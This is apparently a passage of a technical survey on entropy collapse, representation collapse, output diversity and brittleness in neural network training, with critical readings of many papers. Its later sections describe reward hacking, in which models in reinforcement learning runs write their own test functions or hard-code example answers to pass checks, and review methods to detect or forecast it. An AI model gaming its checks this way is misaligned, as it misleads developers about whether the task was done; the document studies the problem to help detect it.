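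They compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on random ones. Random labels follow no rule, so a network can fit them only by memorising. The table gives results for one image classifier, InceptionV3. The last column gives a different distance measure, which uses only activations.

| Training | Difference between classes, weights and activations | Difference between classes, activations alone |
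|---|---|---|
| None | 0.008 | 13.6 |
| Random labels | 0.012 | 29.6 |
| Correct labels | 0.365 | 15.7 |

The combined measure clearly separated the network that had learned from the one that had memorised. A measure based on activations alone gave the memorising network the largest difference. A measure based on output probabilities ranked these three networks correctly, but it gave an untrained network of another type a higher value than a trained one.

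The entropy of the connection patterns did not consistently indicate memorisation. Khaitan and Banerjee write that it fell when InceptionV3 trained on correct labels, but their results show a rise from 0.043 to 0.299. The memorising version of InceptionV3 had the lowest entropy, 0.023. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, memorisation instead produced the highest entropy, 0.508, compared with 0.425 for correct labels.

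All these measurements describe finished networks, so they do not show when the difference appears during training. Random labels are also an extreme case. They give a network nothing to generalise from, so a developer could recognise them from held-out accuracy alone. A model that had memorised a few hundred test questions among millions of useful examples would be much harder to identify, and Khaitan and Banerjee did not test one.

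## Attention entropy and the shape of internal representations

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also compute probability distributions internally. These distributions, called attention weights, determine how each layer combines information from different tokens. Some researchers monitor the entropy of these weights for signs of unstable training.

For each token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. Token i's score for token j is the dot product of i's query and j's key. Softmax turns token i's scores into weights that sum to one, and the layer's output for token i is the weighted average of all the values. A layer does this in several parallel units called heads.

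Row i of the attention matrix contains the weights that token i gives to each token in the text. The attention entropy of a row is the entropy of its weights, and that of the whole matrix is the average over its rows. In a text of eight tokens, a row with equal weights of 0.125 has an entropy of 2.08 nats, while a row with a weight of 0.93 on one token and 0.01 on each of the others has an entropy of 0.39 nats. A matrix with half its rows of each type has an entropy of 1.23 nats. Attention entropy differs from token entropy, which measures uncertainty about the next token. A model can attend to a single token and still assign similar probabilities to many possible next tokens.

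### Unstable training and the question of timing

In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) claim that a collapse in attention entropy accompanies unstable training. In an image classifier, attention entropy dipped sharply when the loss oscillated early in training. When they doubled the learning rate, attention entropy fell to near zero and training diverged, meaning the loss grew out of control. They found similar patterns in speech recognition and translation.

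Zhai and colleagues write that instability and entropy collapse appear "in tandem", but they give no number of steps between them. Their curves therefore show that the two occur together, not that collapse comes first. A translation model with 50 encoder and 50 decoder layers had a small entropy collapse but recovered and converged, so an alarm would have been false. Their 32-layer language model showed neither instability nor collapse. They suggest that collapse is less likely in such models because each token can attend only to earlier ones. Most current language models share this restriction.

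To test for a causal link, they divided all the attention scores in an image classifier by a temperature, which they suddenly cut from 1 to 0.1. Making the cut at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, drove attention entropy in the first layer close to zero and made training unstable. When they made it at epoch 50, entropy fell less and the model recovered, although it ended with lower accuracy. In further tests at epoch 10, temperatures below 0.15 caused instability, but those above 0.16 did not.

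The unstable runs were also those in which the curvature of the loss crossed a stability threshold, beyond which the optimiser's steps overshoot. The experiment shows that suddenly sharpening attention can destabilise training, but it does not isolate the effect of entropy, because multiplying every score by ten also changes the layers' outputs and gradients. The researchers measured curvature only once per epoch, too rarely to show whether curvature or entropy changed first. They accept that it remains unclear whether the relationship is causal.

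Loss spikes, or sudden jumps in training loss, can also begin outside attention. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes one in a two-parameter model, which has no attention. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) attributes spikes to the optimiser's running estimate of squared gradients. In one language transformer, all seven spikes corresponded to sustained periods of excessive curvature. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports a spike that changed the statistics of the feedforward weights, which process each token separately, but left those of the query, key and value weights largely unchanged. An alarm based on attention could miss such failures.

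### How large scores permit low entropy

Zhai and colleagues prove a lower bound on attention entropy. It depends on a number s that limits the overall size of a row of scores. They calculate s from the spectral norms of two matrices, one built from the query and key weights and the other from the token representations. A matrix's spectral norm is the most that it can stretch any vector. For a text of T tokens, entropy is lowest when one token's score stands above all the others, which are equal, by the largest gap that s allows:

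g = s √(T / (T − 1))

The bound is the entropy of that row:

entropy ≥ ln(1 + (T − 1)e⁻ᵍ) + g(T − 1)e⁻ᵍ / (1 + (T − 1)e⁻ᵍ)

With 100 tokens, the minimum entropy is 2.48 nats when s is 5, 0.047 when s is 10 and about 0.000004 when s is 20. Doubling the scores can therefore remove almost all the entropy. The bound guarantees high entropy when scores are small, but large scores don't necessarily lower it, since a row of equal scores gives uniform attention however large they are.

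The proposed remedy, σReparam, controls the spectral norm of each weight matrix W. The network uses

Ŵ = γW / (spectral norm of W)

where γ is a single learned number that starts at 1. The spectral norm of Ŵ is then exactly γ. Zhai and colleagues argue that adaptive optimisers such as Adam otherwise make the spectral norms of large matrices grow quickly. The method slows this growth without setting a fixed limit, because γ can still increase.

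In image classification, training with the original design diverged for seven of eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up. With σReparam and no layer normalisation, it converged for all eight, and accuracy averaged 81.4%. The table gives results for translation models with equal numbers of encoder and decoder layers. DeepNorm rescales the skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. BLEU measures overlap with reference translations.

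| Design | Layers in each half | Diverged, original | Diverged, with σReparam | Test BLEU, original | Test BLEU, with σReparam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 29.0 | 28.7 |
| Standard | 50 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | none | 28.5 |
| Standard | 100 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | none | none |
| DeepNorm | 50 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 29.2 | 28.3 |
| DeepNorm | 100 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 29.2 | 28.0 |

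The method clearly made training more reliable, but it slightly lowered translation quality in the runs that already worked. The result is weaker evidence about entropy, because the researchers applied the method to every linear layer, not only to queries and keys. Fixing γ at 1 also kept training stable, but image accuracy was only 69.8%, compared with 81.9% when the network learned γ. Zhai and colleagues write that σReparam adds no overhead, but in their timings it increased the time per translation step from 1,700 to 2,200 milliseconds. Speech recognition steps took 450 milliseconds either way.

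### What large training runs limit and monitor

Developers of large models now often limit attention scores more directly. Query-key normalisation rescales every query and key to a standard size before the network computes scores, so the scores no longer grow with the weight matrices. Clipping shrinks a head's query and key weights only when that head's largest score exceeds a limit. If the largest score is twice the limit, multiplying both sets of weights by 0.71 brings it back to the limit.

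Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* that Kimi K2, a large language model trained with clipping, completed training on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. That run alone does not show how many spikes clipping prevented. Limiting scores also does not guarantee high entropy. If one of 100 tokens has a score of 10 and the others have 0, the entropy is only 0.05 nats.

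Huang and colleagues report that developers commonly monitor the size of gradients and weights, and that in the largest runs they also monitor attention entropy and maximum attention scores. These attention measures are harder to obtain than token entropy because most models now use FlashAttention, which saves memory by never storing the full attention matrix. For one head and 8,000 tokens, that matrix would contain 64 million weights. Developers have to modify FlashAttention or repeat part of the calculation to read the largest score.

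Many interventions still depend on the loss itself. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes another large language model, compared the loss with its median over a trailing window of about 1% of training. It continued training through a narrow spike but returned to an earlier checkpoint after a cluster of wide ones. This method detects a spike immediately but does not forecast it.

Huang and colleagues obtained an earlier signal from weight updates. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters and deliberately rounded numbers in the part of FlashAttention that computes gradients. They used the exponential of a spectral entropy to measure how evenly the change in the query, key and value weights over 500 steps was spread across directions. By step 15,000 of the run with the harshest rounding, this measure was 87% of its value in a healthy run, while the same measure on the weights themselves was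 97%. Loss and gradient size were still falling at that point, and the loss did not start rising until about step 19,000.

That is around 4,000 steps of warning, but it relies on comparison with a healthy run identical except for the rounding, which a developer training a new model would not normally have. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that healthy updates can be concentrated in a few directions too. With the mildest rounding, a related measure was 9.9% lower than in the healthy run at step 35,000, yet they report no upturn in that run's loss. An alarm sensitive enough to catch this deviation might have been very early or false.

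The model was a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. The rounding fault barely changed the entropy of the router's probabilities, which differed from the healthy run's by less than 0.6% at step 15,000. Among publicly released models, average router entropy ranged from 49% to 94% of its maximum, so no single lower limit would suit all of them.

### When tokens become alike

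Low attention entropy is different from rank collapse, in which the representations of different tokens in a text become nearly identical. The rank of a matrix is its number of independent rows, so a matrix with identical nonzero rows has rank 1. The table shows three attention patterns for eight tokens.

| Attention pattern | Attention entropy (nats) | Rank of attention matrix | Attention outputs |
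|---|---|---|---|
| Each token attends only to itself | 0 | 8 | Can all differ |
| Every token attends only to the first | 0 | 1 | Identical |
| Every token attends equally to all eight | 2.08 | 1 | Identical |

Entropy collapse and rank collapse occur together when every token concentrates its attention on the same token. *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (2025) calls this malignant collapse and reports that it usually makes the model crash. The paper calls the collapse benign when attention is concentrated but the attention matrix keeps a high rank. It reports near-zero entropy in both a crashed model and a normal one, so an alarm based on entropy alone could not distinguish between them.

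Rank collapse can also occur with high entropy. In *Force without transmission* (2026), attention in collapsed networks was almost uniform, with entropy at 94% to 99% of its maximum, compared with 65% to 69% in healthy networks. An alarm for falling entropy would have missed this collapse. None of the eight collapsed networks in the main study recovered during 4,000 further steps. Additional loss terms did not repair them, and only restoring the strength of the skip connections did.

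In *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) calculated when rank collapse and entropy collapse occur in an untrained network. Small query and key weights produce nearly uniform attention and rank collapse, while large ones cause entropy collapse, concentrating attention on a few arbitrary tokens. For very long texts, a sharp threshold separates the two. Strong skip connections can prevent rank collapse but not entropy collapse. In tests, 60-layer networks that started with either failure did not train successfully.

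The threshold seems to make the two failures mutually exclusive, but it applies to each layer separately and rises as tokens become more alike. If ρ is the average cosine similarity between tokens and the representations have a standard size, the threshold is √(2 / (1 − ρ)). Above it, one attention layer changes the similarity to

ρ / (1 − √(2(1 − ρ)) / β)

where β measures the scale of the scores. Suppose β is 2.83, twice the threshold for unrelated tokens, and ρ starts at 0.2. The first three layers have concentrated attention but still raise the similarity to 0.36, 0.60 and 0.88. By the fourth layer the threshold is 4.08, so attention becomes nearly uniform and the tokens merge. The same network therefore has entropy collapse in its early layers and rank collapse in its later ones. This example omits feedforward layers and skip connections, and strong skip connections would slow the merging.

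A model can have very similar token representations without having failed. In *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, Masumura and Taki (2025) trained a 350-million-parameter GPT-2 model that reached a perplexity of 20.9, even though the most common similarity between tokens was close to 1 in two of the layers they examined. Carrying attention scores over from one layer to the next made the tokens less alike and improved perplexity to 19.6, though part of that gain could come from other effects of the new design.

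### Collapse across inputs and the Collapse Index

Representation collapse is a loss of variation across inputs, whereas rank collapse is a loss of variation across the tokens within one input. Kalinowski (2026), in *Monitoring Neural Training with Topology*, distinguishes complete collapse, where a network gives nearly the same output vector for every input, from dimensional collapse, where most of the variation lies along a few directions. A network could have rank collapse without representation collapse if it gave all the tokens in a sentence the same vector but used a different vector for each sentence.

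Kalinowski's Collapse Index tracks the shape formed by a layer's vectors. A program links each vector to its nearest neighbours and fills in the triangles and larger groups that these links form. It then counts separate pieces, loops and enclosed voids. After each epoch it updates only the neighbourhoods of the vectors that moved most. The index is a weighted sum of four kinds of signal, each standardised within the run:

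- The fragility of the loops, measured by how close they are to an edited link, has a weight of 0.40.
- Churn, the rate of change in the structure's essential pieces, has a weight of 0.30.
- The share of the calculation that the program had to revisit has a weight of 0.15.
- Falls in the numbers of pieces, loops and voids have a weight of 0.05 each.

Kalinowski chose the weights by intuition. In the language experiments, removing any one of the three most heavily weighted signals changed the correlation with later performance by at most 0.04. Standardising within a run may also make the index look more useful than it would be in practice, because a developer partway through training does not know the average or spread of later values.

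Kalinowski tested the index by fine-tuning three small language models for 30 epochs to judge how similar two sentences are. For two of them, Kalinowski reports that the index rose about four to five epochs before performance fell. For the third, bert-base, a higher index tended to precede better performance, with average correlations of 0.31 to 0.59 depending on the layer, so an alarm based on a rising index would have tended to warn of a decline before performance improved.

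The lead is the delay at which the index and performance were most strongly correlated, which Kalinowski identified after training. It is not the time between an alarm and a failure, and Kalinowski neither sets an alarm threshold nor counts false alarms. Two quantities that drift steadily over 30 epochs can correlate strongly at many delays. Depending on the model, the delayed correlation was stronger than the immediate one in 52% to 66% of configurations, but picking the best delay makes that result more likely.

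The main baseline was IsoScore, which is 1 when variation is equal in all directions and approaches 0 as it concentrates in a few. In the language experiments, the index moved 1.4 epochs before IsoScore on average. In experiments on knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, it led IsoScore in 30% of cases and roughly tied in 40%. Kalinowski writes that IsoScore tended to rise as performance fell, and interprets this as a sign of dimensional collapse. But by the paper's definition, a rising IsoScore means that variation is becoming more even, which is the opposite of collapse.

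The amount of computation grew roughly in proportion to the share of vectors the program updated. But the program also has to run the model on a set of sentences after every epoch to get fresh vectors. If those sentences have labels, the same run can produce a validation score with almost no extra computation.

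## Whether less varied models are more brittle

Developers who worry about falling entropy are often more concerned about the finished model than the training run, because the model might fail when its task changes. They reason that low token entropy makes sampled answers alike, and that a model whose answers are all alike has few ways to do the task. If a change in the task defeats its usual method, it has no alternative. For example, a model that answered every question about dates by calling a calendar program would fail without the program, while one that sometimes counted the days itself could still answer.

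The first step has some support. Jin and colleagues found that the diversity of a model's answers was strongly correlated with its token entropy during training. But *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect token-level diversity and output diversity differently, so the two need not change together.

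The later steps of the argument are weaker, because a model may be able to use methods that it rarely samples, and one general method can be enough. Column addition works for any two numbers, so a model that always used it would handle new numbers better than one that switched between memorised tricks. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on about 600 problems ended with less than a third of the entropy of one trained on all 17,000, yet they performed comparably on the tests.

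### Preference training and new inputs

The best-known counterexample comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to score well with the reward model. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning alone, using versions of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. It concluded that RLHF generalises better to new inputs but produces much less varied outputs.

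The experiments covered two tasks, summarising and following instructions. Models trained to summarise Reddit posts were tested on news articles, and models trained to follow instructions were tested on instructions from other sources. There were two instruction tests, and each prompt in the harder one contained several steps that often built on each other. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer, and the generalisation gap was how far a model's win rate fell between familiar and new inputs. This gap is the closest measure of brittleness, because a model that scores very well on familiar inputs can fall a long way and still score well on new ones.

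To measure diversity, the researchers sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs. They counted distinct word sequences, compared sentence embeddings (vectors that represent meaning), and used a language model to look for contradictions between outputs.

| Change in inputs | RLHF score on new inputs | Generalisation gap with RLHF | Diversity with RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts to news articles | Higher | Similar | Much lower on two of three measures |
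| Instructions from other sources | Higher | Similar | No meaningful difference found |
| Instructions with several steps | Higher | Much smaller | No meaningful difference found |

Diversity clearly fell in the summarisation task, but the clear gain in generalisation came in the instruction task. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their diversity measures work poorly on the instruction task's longer answers, so a loss there may have gone unnoticed. The summarisation result best contradicts the brittleness argument, because diversity fell sharply while the generalisation gap stayed about the same.

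Two other results suggest that the relationship depends on how diversity changes. The researchers also sampled 16 summaries from the supervised model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This method performed better than RLHF on news articles, and its outputs for different inputs were about as varied as the supervised model's or more varied. Good performance on new inputs therefore did not require diversity across inputs to fall. When the researchers strengthened the KL penalty in RLHF, performance fell along with the diversity of answers to the same input, whereas in the comparison with supervised training, lower diversity had accompanied better performance.

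*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review, similarly reports that RLHF models generalise impressively to new prompts, have low output entropy and sometimes lose calibration. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on generalisation error that shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving the bound takes four times as much data. The proof assumes a linear reward model and a condition on how well the features are covered. This bound does not test whether varied models cope better with a changed task.

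### Sameness within and between models

Newer studies measure uniformity on a larger scale. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots. For 100 of these questions, the researchers sampled 50 answers from each model and calculated the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings. The average similarity exceeded 0.8 for 79% of model-question pairs. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a social media page.

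A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar answers that express different ideas usually are. Jiang and colleagues found that random pairs of answers, mostly to different questions, scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but they call this only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these did, so some excess similarity remains. Neither study has a matched set of human answers, so we don't know how much of that excess is peculiar to language models.

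Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, in which many models write a metaphor about time. In 750 new responses from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. Among the 617 responses that used a single metaphor, the share was 85.1%, and the entropy over metaphors was the same as if 1.86 metaphors were equally common. The responses did concentrate on one metaphor, but time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

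Both studies measure uniformity, but neither tests brittleness by changing a task and checking whether the models still succeed. Most of the questions also have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, models often repeated some of the same phrases when a question was reworded. This could even be a strength, since on a factual question, giving the same answer after rewording would improve a model's score on a robustness test.

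Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased diversity. This is evidence that a model can give more than its narrow set of default answers. The evidence is incomplete, because the rarer metaphors came mostly from five models that tended to offer several to choose from, and the researchers did not test whether each model had the same alternatives. Producing a different metaphor on request is also easier than finding a different way to solve a problem when the usual one has failed.

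A group of similar models could be brittle even if each is reliable alone. Suppose three models each answer 10% of questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong at most 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same errors, voting leaves the rate at 10%. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not give real diversity, but they measured the similarity of answers to open-ended questions, not shared errors. A developer who relies on one model to check another would need to measure how often both make the same errors.

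### Confidence that no longer separates right from wrong

Overconfidence is a form of brittleness for any system that uses a model's confidence to decide when to ask for help. If confidence stays high on questions the model gets wrong, the system will return wrong answers instead of sending them to a person.

In Jin and colleagues' runs, overconfidence grew with entropy collapse, and GRPO narrowed the gap in average log-probability per token between right and wrong answers. The gap narrowed most when the entropy bonus had a weight of −0.001, less in the ordinary run, and less still at 0.001 and 0.002. Entropy collapse followed the same order, a match that would occur by chance once in 24 times. Because the researchers chose the weights, this is better evidence than a correlation between unrelated runs, but it does not show that entropy itself caused the narrowing, since the bonus also changes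 everything else the model learns.

Jin and colleagues interpret the narrower gap as a loss of the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but a narrower gap alone does not establish this. Suppose right answers have an average log-probability of −0.3 and wrong ones −0.5, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. A randomly chosen right answer then scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 76% of the time. If training halves the gap but leaves the spread unchanged, this figure drops to 64%. If training halves every log-probability, the spread halves along with the gap, and the figure stays at 76%. In the second case, the model has become more confident but ranks its answers as well as before, so a developer could correct the problem by rescaling its confidence, which would not work in the first case.

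The experiment compares models that have already been trained, so it can't show how early a warning would come. Entropy on the text of the prompts fell more during training for prompts from the training subject than for others, which might make it a better sign of unfamiliar questions. But Jin and colleagues found that this entropy correlated only weakly with the accuracy of the answers.

### Corrupted images and rising entropy

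In image recognition, brittleness can appear as high entropy. *Feature Collapse Under Corruption*, a study presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, examined natural image corruptions, which can include blur, noise or fog. It reports that corruption often pushes a network's internal features into a high-entropy state, in which predictions depend on a few fragile features.

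This change is in the opposite direction from the usual warning, but the comparison is also different. Token entropy falls during training on familiar prompts, whereas this feature entropy rises when a trained network receives a damaged image. A network's outputs could become more certain during training, and its internal features could still become disordered when the input changed. An alarm for falling output entropy would be unsuited to detecting that disorder, because it measures a different quantity on different inputs and responds to a fall rather than a rise.

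The proposed remedy, Dem-HEC, makes small changes to training images that raise their feature entropy, then fine-tunes the network on the original and altered images. An earlier copy of the network serves as a teacher to keep predictions stable. According to the study, this improves robustness in several types of network without reducing accuracy on clean images. The gain supports training on such images but does not by itself establish that high entropy caused the errors, because training on altered images can improve robustness whatever their entropy. A fair control would use random changes of the same size.

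### High scores without the intended work

Reward hacking produces a different kind of failure, in which the model reliably satisfies the scorer but may be useless for anything else. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute reward hacking to compressing what people want into a simple score, so that different behaviours can earn the same reward. For example, a checker that looks only at the final answer cannot distinguish a valid proof from a fabricated argument that reaches the same conclusion.

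Entropy has the same limitation. Suppose a model either solves a problem honestly or hacks the test. When 1% of its answers are hacks, the entropy of this choice is 0.056 nats. It rises to 0.693 nats when half are hacks and returns to 0.056 when 99% are. An alarm for falling entropy could therefore go off only after hacking had spread to half of the answers. Even the peak would be hard to see in token entropy, because 0.693 nats spread over a 500-token answer adds only 0.0014 nats per token. Other tokens may change as well, so real curves can look different, but entropy alone doesn't show whether a model is learning to solve problems or to cheat.

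Measures of variety in wording have a similar weakness, because a model could phrase the same hack in a hundred ways, or solve every problem without hacking in one fixed format.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, looked inside the reward model instead. They trained it to keep only the information that helps predict people's preferences. If X is the text, S the reward model's internal representation of it and Y the human ranking, training maximises

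I(S;Y) − β I(X;S|Y)

The first term rewards information about the ranking, the second penalises other details of the text, and the weight β sets the balance between them. Simulations used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. With an ordinary reward model, the reward used for training kept rising late in the run while the simulated human score fell. With InfoRM, both kept rising.

The researchers noticed that hacking coincided with many outliers in this internal space. Their Cluster Separation Index measures how far the answers of the model in training have moved from those of the supervised model it started from, a comparison that entropy lacks. If two models give equally uniform answers but only one has moved far from the normal answers, only that one will have a high index.

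A later version by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, turns this into a statistical test. If s is an answer's position in the internal space, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the supervised model's answers, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

The Mahalanobis distance, D, measures distance in standard deviations and allows for correlations between directions. If the supervised model's answers follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution. In two dimensions, for example, only 1% of those answers would have a D² above 9.21. The method flags answers beyond the 1% limit and reports the share it flags, called the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability.

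As a baseline, the method should flag about 10 out of 1,000 answers from the supervised model, and more than 20 would be very unusual. These figures assume that answers follow a normal distribution, which real answers may not, so a developer would do better to measure the baseline. Miao and colleagues tested the link between outliers and hacking with four language models and 15 datasets. They used GPT-4 to identify the hacked answers, so the reliability of their result depends on how accurately GPT-4 did this.

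*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) found fewer outliers on four datasets with a new training method. It took the link between outliers and hacking from the earlier work, so it applies the index but does not independently test it.

The approach would probably miss a hack that the supervised model already used occasionally, because the hack would lie among that model's normal answers, and it might flag a new but legitimate method as an outlier. It also requires the special reward model, because Miao and colleagues did not see the same outliers in an ordinary one. Like the survey's other examples of detection during training, it mainly detects hacking that has already begun, which can still be early enough to stop a run before the damage grows.

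### Forecasting hacking before a run

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict, before training started, when hacking would take over. They recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs in which models with 0.6 billion or 4 billion parameters wrote code for programming problems. In most runs, a loophole let the model write its own test function and pass it. In the others, the model could hard-code the answers to examples shown in the prompt. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks.

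The starting rate of hacking poorly predicted its onset. Some models that hacked more often before training took longer to reach the halfway point. The order of problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem also affected onset. If a hack appears in 0.5% of answers, a group of 16 answers has an 8% chance of containing one, and a group of 64 has a 27% chance. Once a hack appears and scores well, training reinforces it. Sampling widely can therefore help a model find loopholes as well as correct solutions.

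SimHack does not simulate the network. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that an answer will be correct, a hack or neither. At each simulated step it draws answers from these probabilities, compares their rewards within each group as GRPO does, and updates the probabilities S:

new S ∝ α × S + β

The factor α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β adds new ones. Both depend on the answers just drawn. A successful hack on one problem can raise the chance of hacking on others, and the simulator learns the strength of these connections from real runs. (The program applies the update to scores and converts them into probabilities with softmax.)

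The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to forecast the results of eight training recipes for the larger one. They compared the forecasts with real runs that they had not used to fit the simulator.

| Basis of the forecast | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack, fitted to ten runs of the smaller model | 11.3% | 0.85 |
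| Five real runs of each target recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

Five real runs of the same recipe missed by almost a quarter, which shows how much onset varies by chance. Any alarm that relies on a typical onset step would have the same problem.

These figures slightly overstate the accuracy of both methods. Both had zero error on the recipe with the lowest learning rate, probably because hacking never took over and the evaluation assigned the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. The 95% confidence interval for SimHack's rank correlation is also wide, from roughly 0.35 to 0.97, because there are only eight recipes.

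In a more practical test, Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose the order of the training problems. They designed several orders, selected four with the simulator and ran them. On average, hacking became dominant 96.6% later than with four ordinary choices of order, and accuracy without hacking, measured before onset, was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Presenting easy problems first, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many alternatives. These results are stronger evidence that the simulator is useful than forecasting accuracy alone, because its forecasts led to better runs.

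The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, not counting the computation needed to estimate the starting probabilities. One run of the larger model took 49. Estimating the probabilities with 1,024 samples for each of 992 problems requires about a million answers, some 20 times as many as an average run of the larger model generates. Developers can reuse the estimate for many recipes that start from the same model, so the method makes most sense for those comparing a large number of recipes. The method also needs a program that recognises the hack, so it could not forecast a hack that nobody had thought to label. The main test used the same loophole and problems for fitting and forecasting.

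SimHack does not use entropy, so its results do not show whether entropy would have improved the forecasts. The Dark Room study comes closer to a direct test, because its agents collapsed by exploiting a secondary reward, but its alarm combined entropy with two other conditions. Deng and colleagues plan to release the answers, rewards and hacking labels from every step of their runs. A researcher could use them to check how often output diversity fell before hacking took over, and how often it fell in runs where hacking never took over. Testing token entropy would also require the models' probabilities, which Deng and colleagues do not describe recording.

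## Methods that keep entropy and diversity up

Researchers have proposed many ways to stop entropy from falling, usually on the assumption that a model with higher entropy explores more and ends up better. Some methods add a term to the loss, some change how individual tokens affect an update, and some reward the model for varied answers or ask it for them. Others change the data, such as by filtering prompts by reward variance or mixing real text with synthetic text. Most of these methods raise entropy, but it is less clear how much they improve the finished model, especially on tasks unlike the training problems.

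### The entropy bonus

An entropy bonus adds a multiple of the model's entropy H to the training objective:

objective = expected reward + α × H

The idea of an entropy bonus is decades old. Cui and colleagues cite a 1991 paper on countering the loss of entropy and a 2008 paper that made entropy part of the objective. They write that researchers considered the bonus necessary in later reinforcement learning algorithms, but that most of the recent work on language models leaves it out.

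A small example explains why the coefficient α is hard to choose. Suppose a model picks the right action with probability p and a wrong one otherwise, and only the right one earns a reward of 1. The slope of the objective with respect to the right action's score is

p(1 − p) × [1 − α ln(p / (1 − p))]

The reward and the bonus balance when ln[p/(1 − p)] equals 1/α. If α is 0.5, they balance at p = 0.88. If α is 0.005, they balance only when the wrong action's probability is about e⁻²⁰⁰, so the bonus does nothing to prevent collapse. If both actions earn the same reward, however, the 1 in the brackets disappears and any positive α pushes the model towards choosing at random. A fixed coefficient can therefore be too weak when one action earns clearly more reward and too strong when both earn the same.

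Only a narrow range of entropy coefficients is useful in practice. In Cui and colleagues' runs, coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect on entropy, 0.005 kept it stable, and 0.01 made it explode. When Xu and colleagues used 0.01 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy grew out of control after about 400 steps, and answers became much longer at the same time.

When every answer to a question earns the same reward, the reward provides no training signal to counter the entropy bonus, so He and colleagues dropped such questions from each batch in the Skywork experiments. This can't fully solve the problem, since Cui and colleagues dropped them too. Even on the remaining questions, many tokens don't affect whether the answer is right.

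He and colleagues also introduced a rule that adjusts the coefficient during training. The rule uses a target entropy, which they set to 0.2 nats. A number c starts at zero, rises by 0.005 after each step with entropy below the target and falls by 0.005 after each step above it. The bonus uses c as its coefficient while entropy is at or below the target and switches off when entropy is higher. After ten steps below the target, c would be 0.05, five times the value that caused an explosion in Cui and colleagues' runs, but the bonus stops as soon as entropy rises above the target.

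The loss requires c to be at least zero, but the published formula sets no lower limit, so a developer has to add one. Otherwise, 40 early steps with entropy above the target would leave c at −0.2, and the entropy bonus would become a penalty that deepens the next fall in entropy.

The rule generally kept entropy above 0.2 in one of the released Skywork models, whose score on AIME 2024 rose steadily. Jin and colleagues tested two targets on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With a target of 0.37 nats, which was the model's entropy before training, the model averaged 45.4% on five mathematics tests, compared with 45.0% for ordinary GRPO. With a target of 0.2, it averaged 43.1%. The rule holds entropy steady, but the developer still has to guess which level is best.

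A KL penalty can also preserve entropy, but it limits learning. He et al. continued training from one checkpoint with a KL coefficient of either 0.001 or zero. With the penalty, the model quickly moved back towards the reference model and barely improved its AIME 2024 score.

### Label smoothing and the confidence penalty

Supervised training has its own versions of these methods. Label smoothing, which developers of image classifiers adopted in the mid-2010s, takes a share ε of the target probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all K classes. With ten classes and an ε of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others, and its entropy is 0.50 nats instead of zero. The ideal gap between the correct class's score and each of the others is then ln 91, or about 4.5, instead of infinite.

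The confidence penalty subtracts a multiple of the output entropy from the loss and leaves the target unchanged. Researchers borrowed it in 2017 from reinforcement learning, where it is called an entropy bonus.

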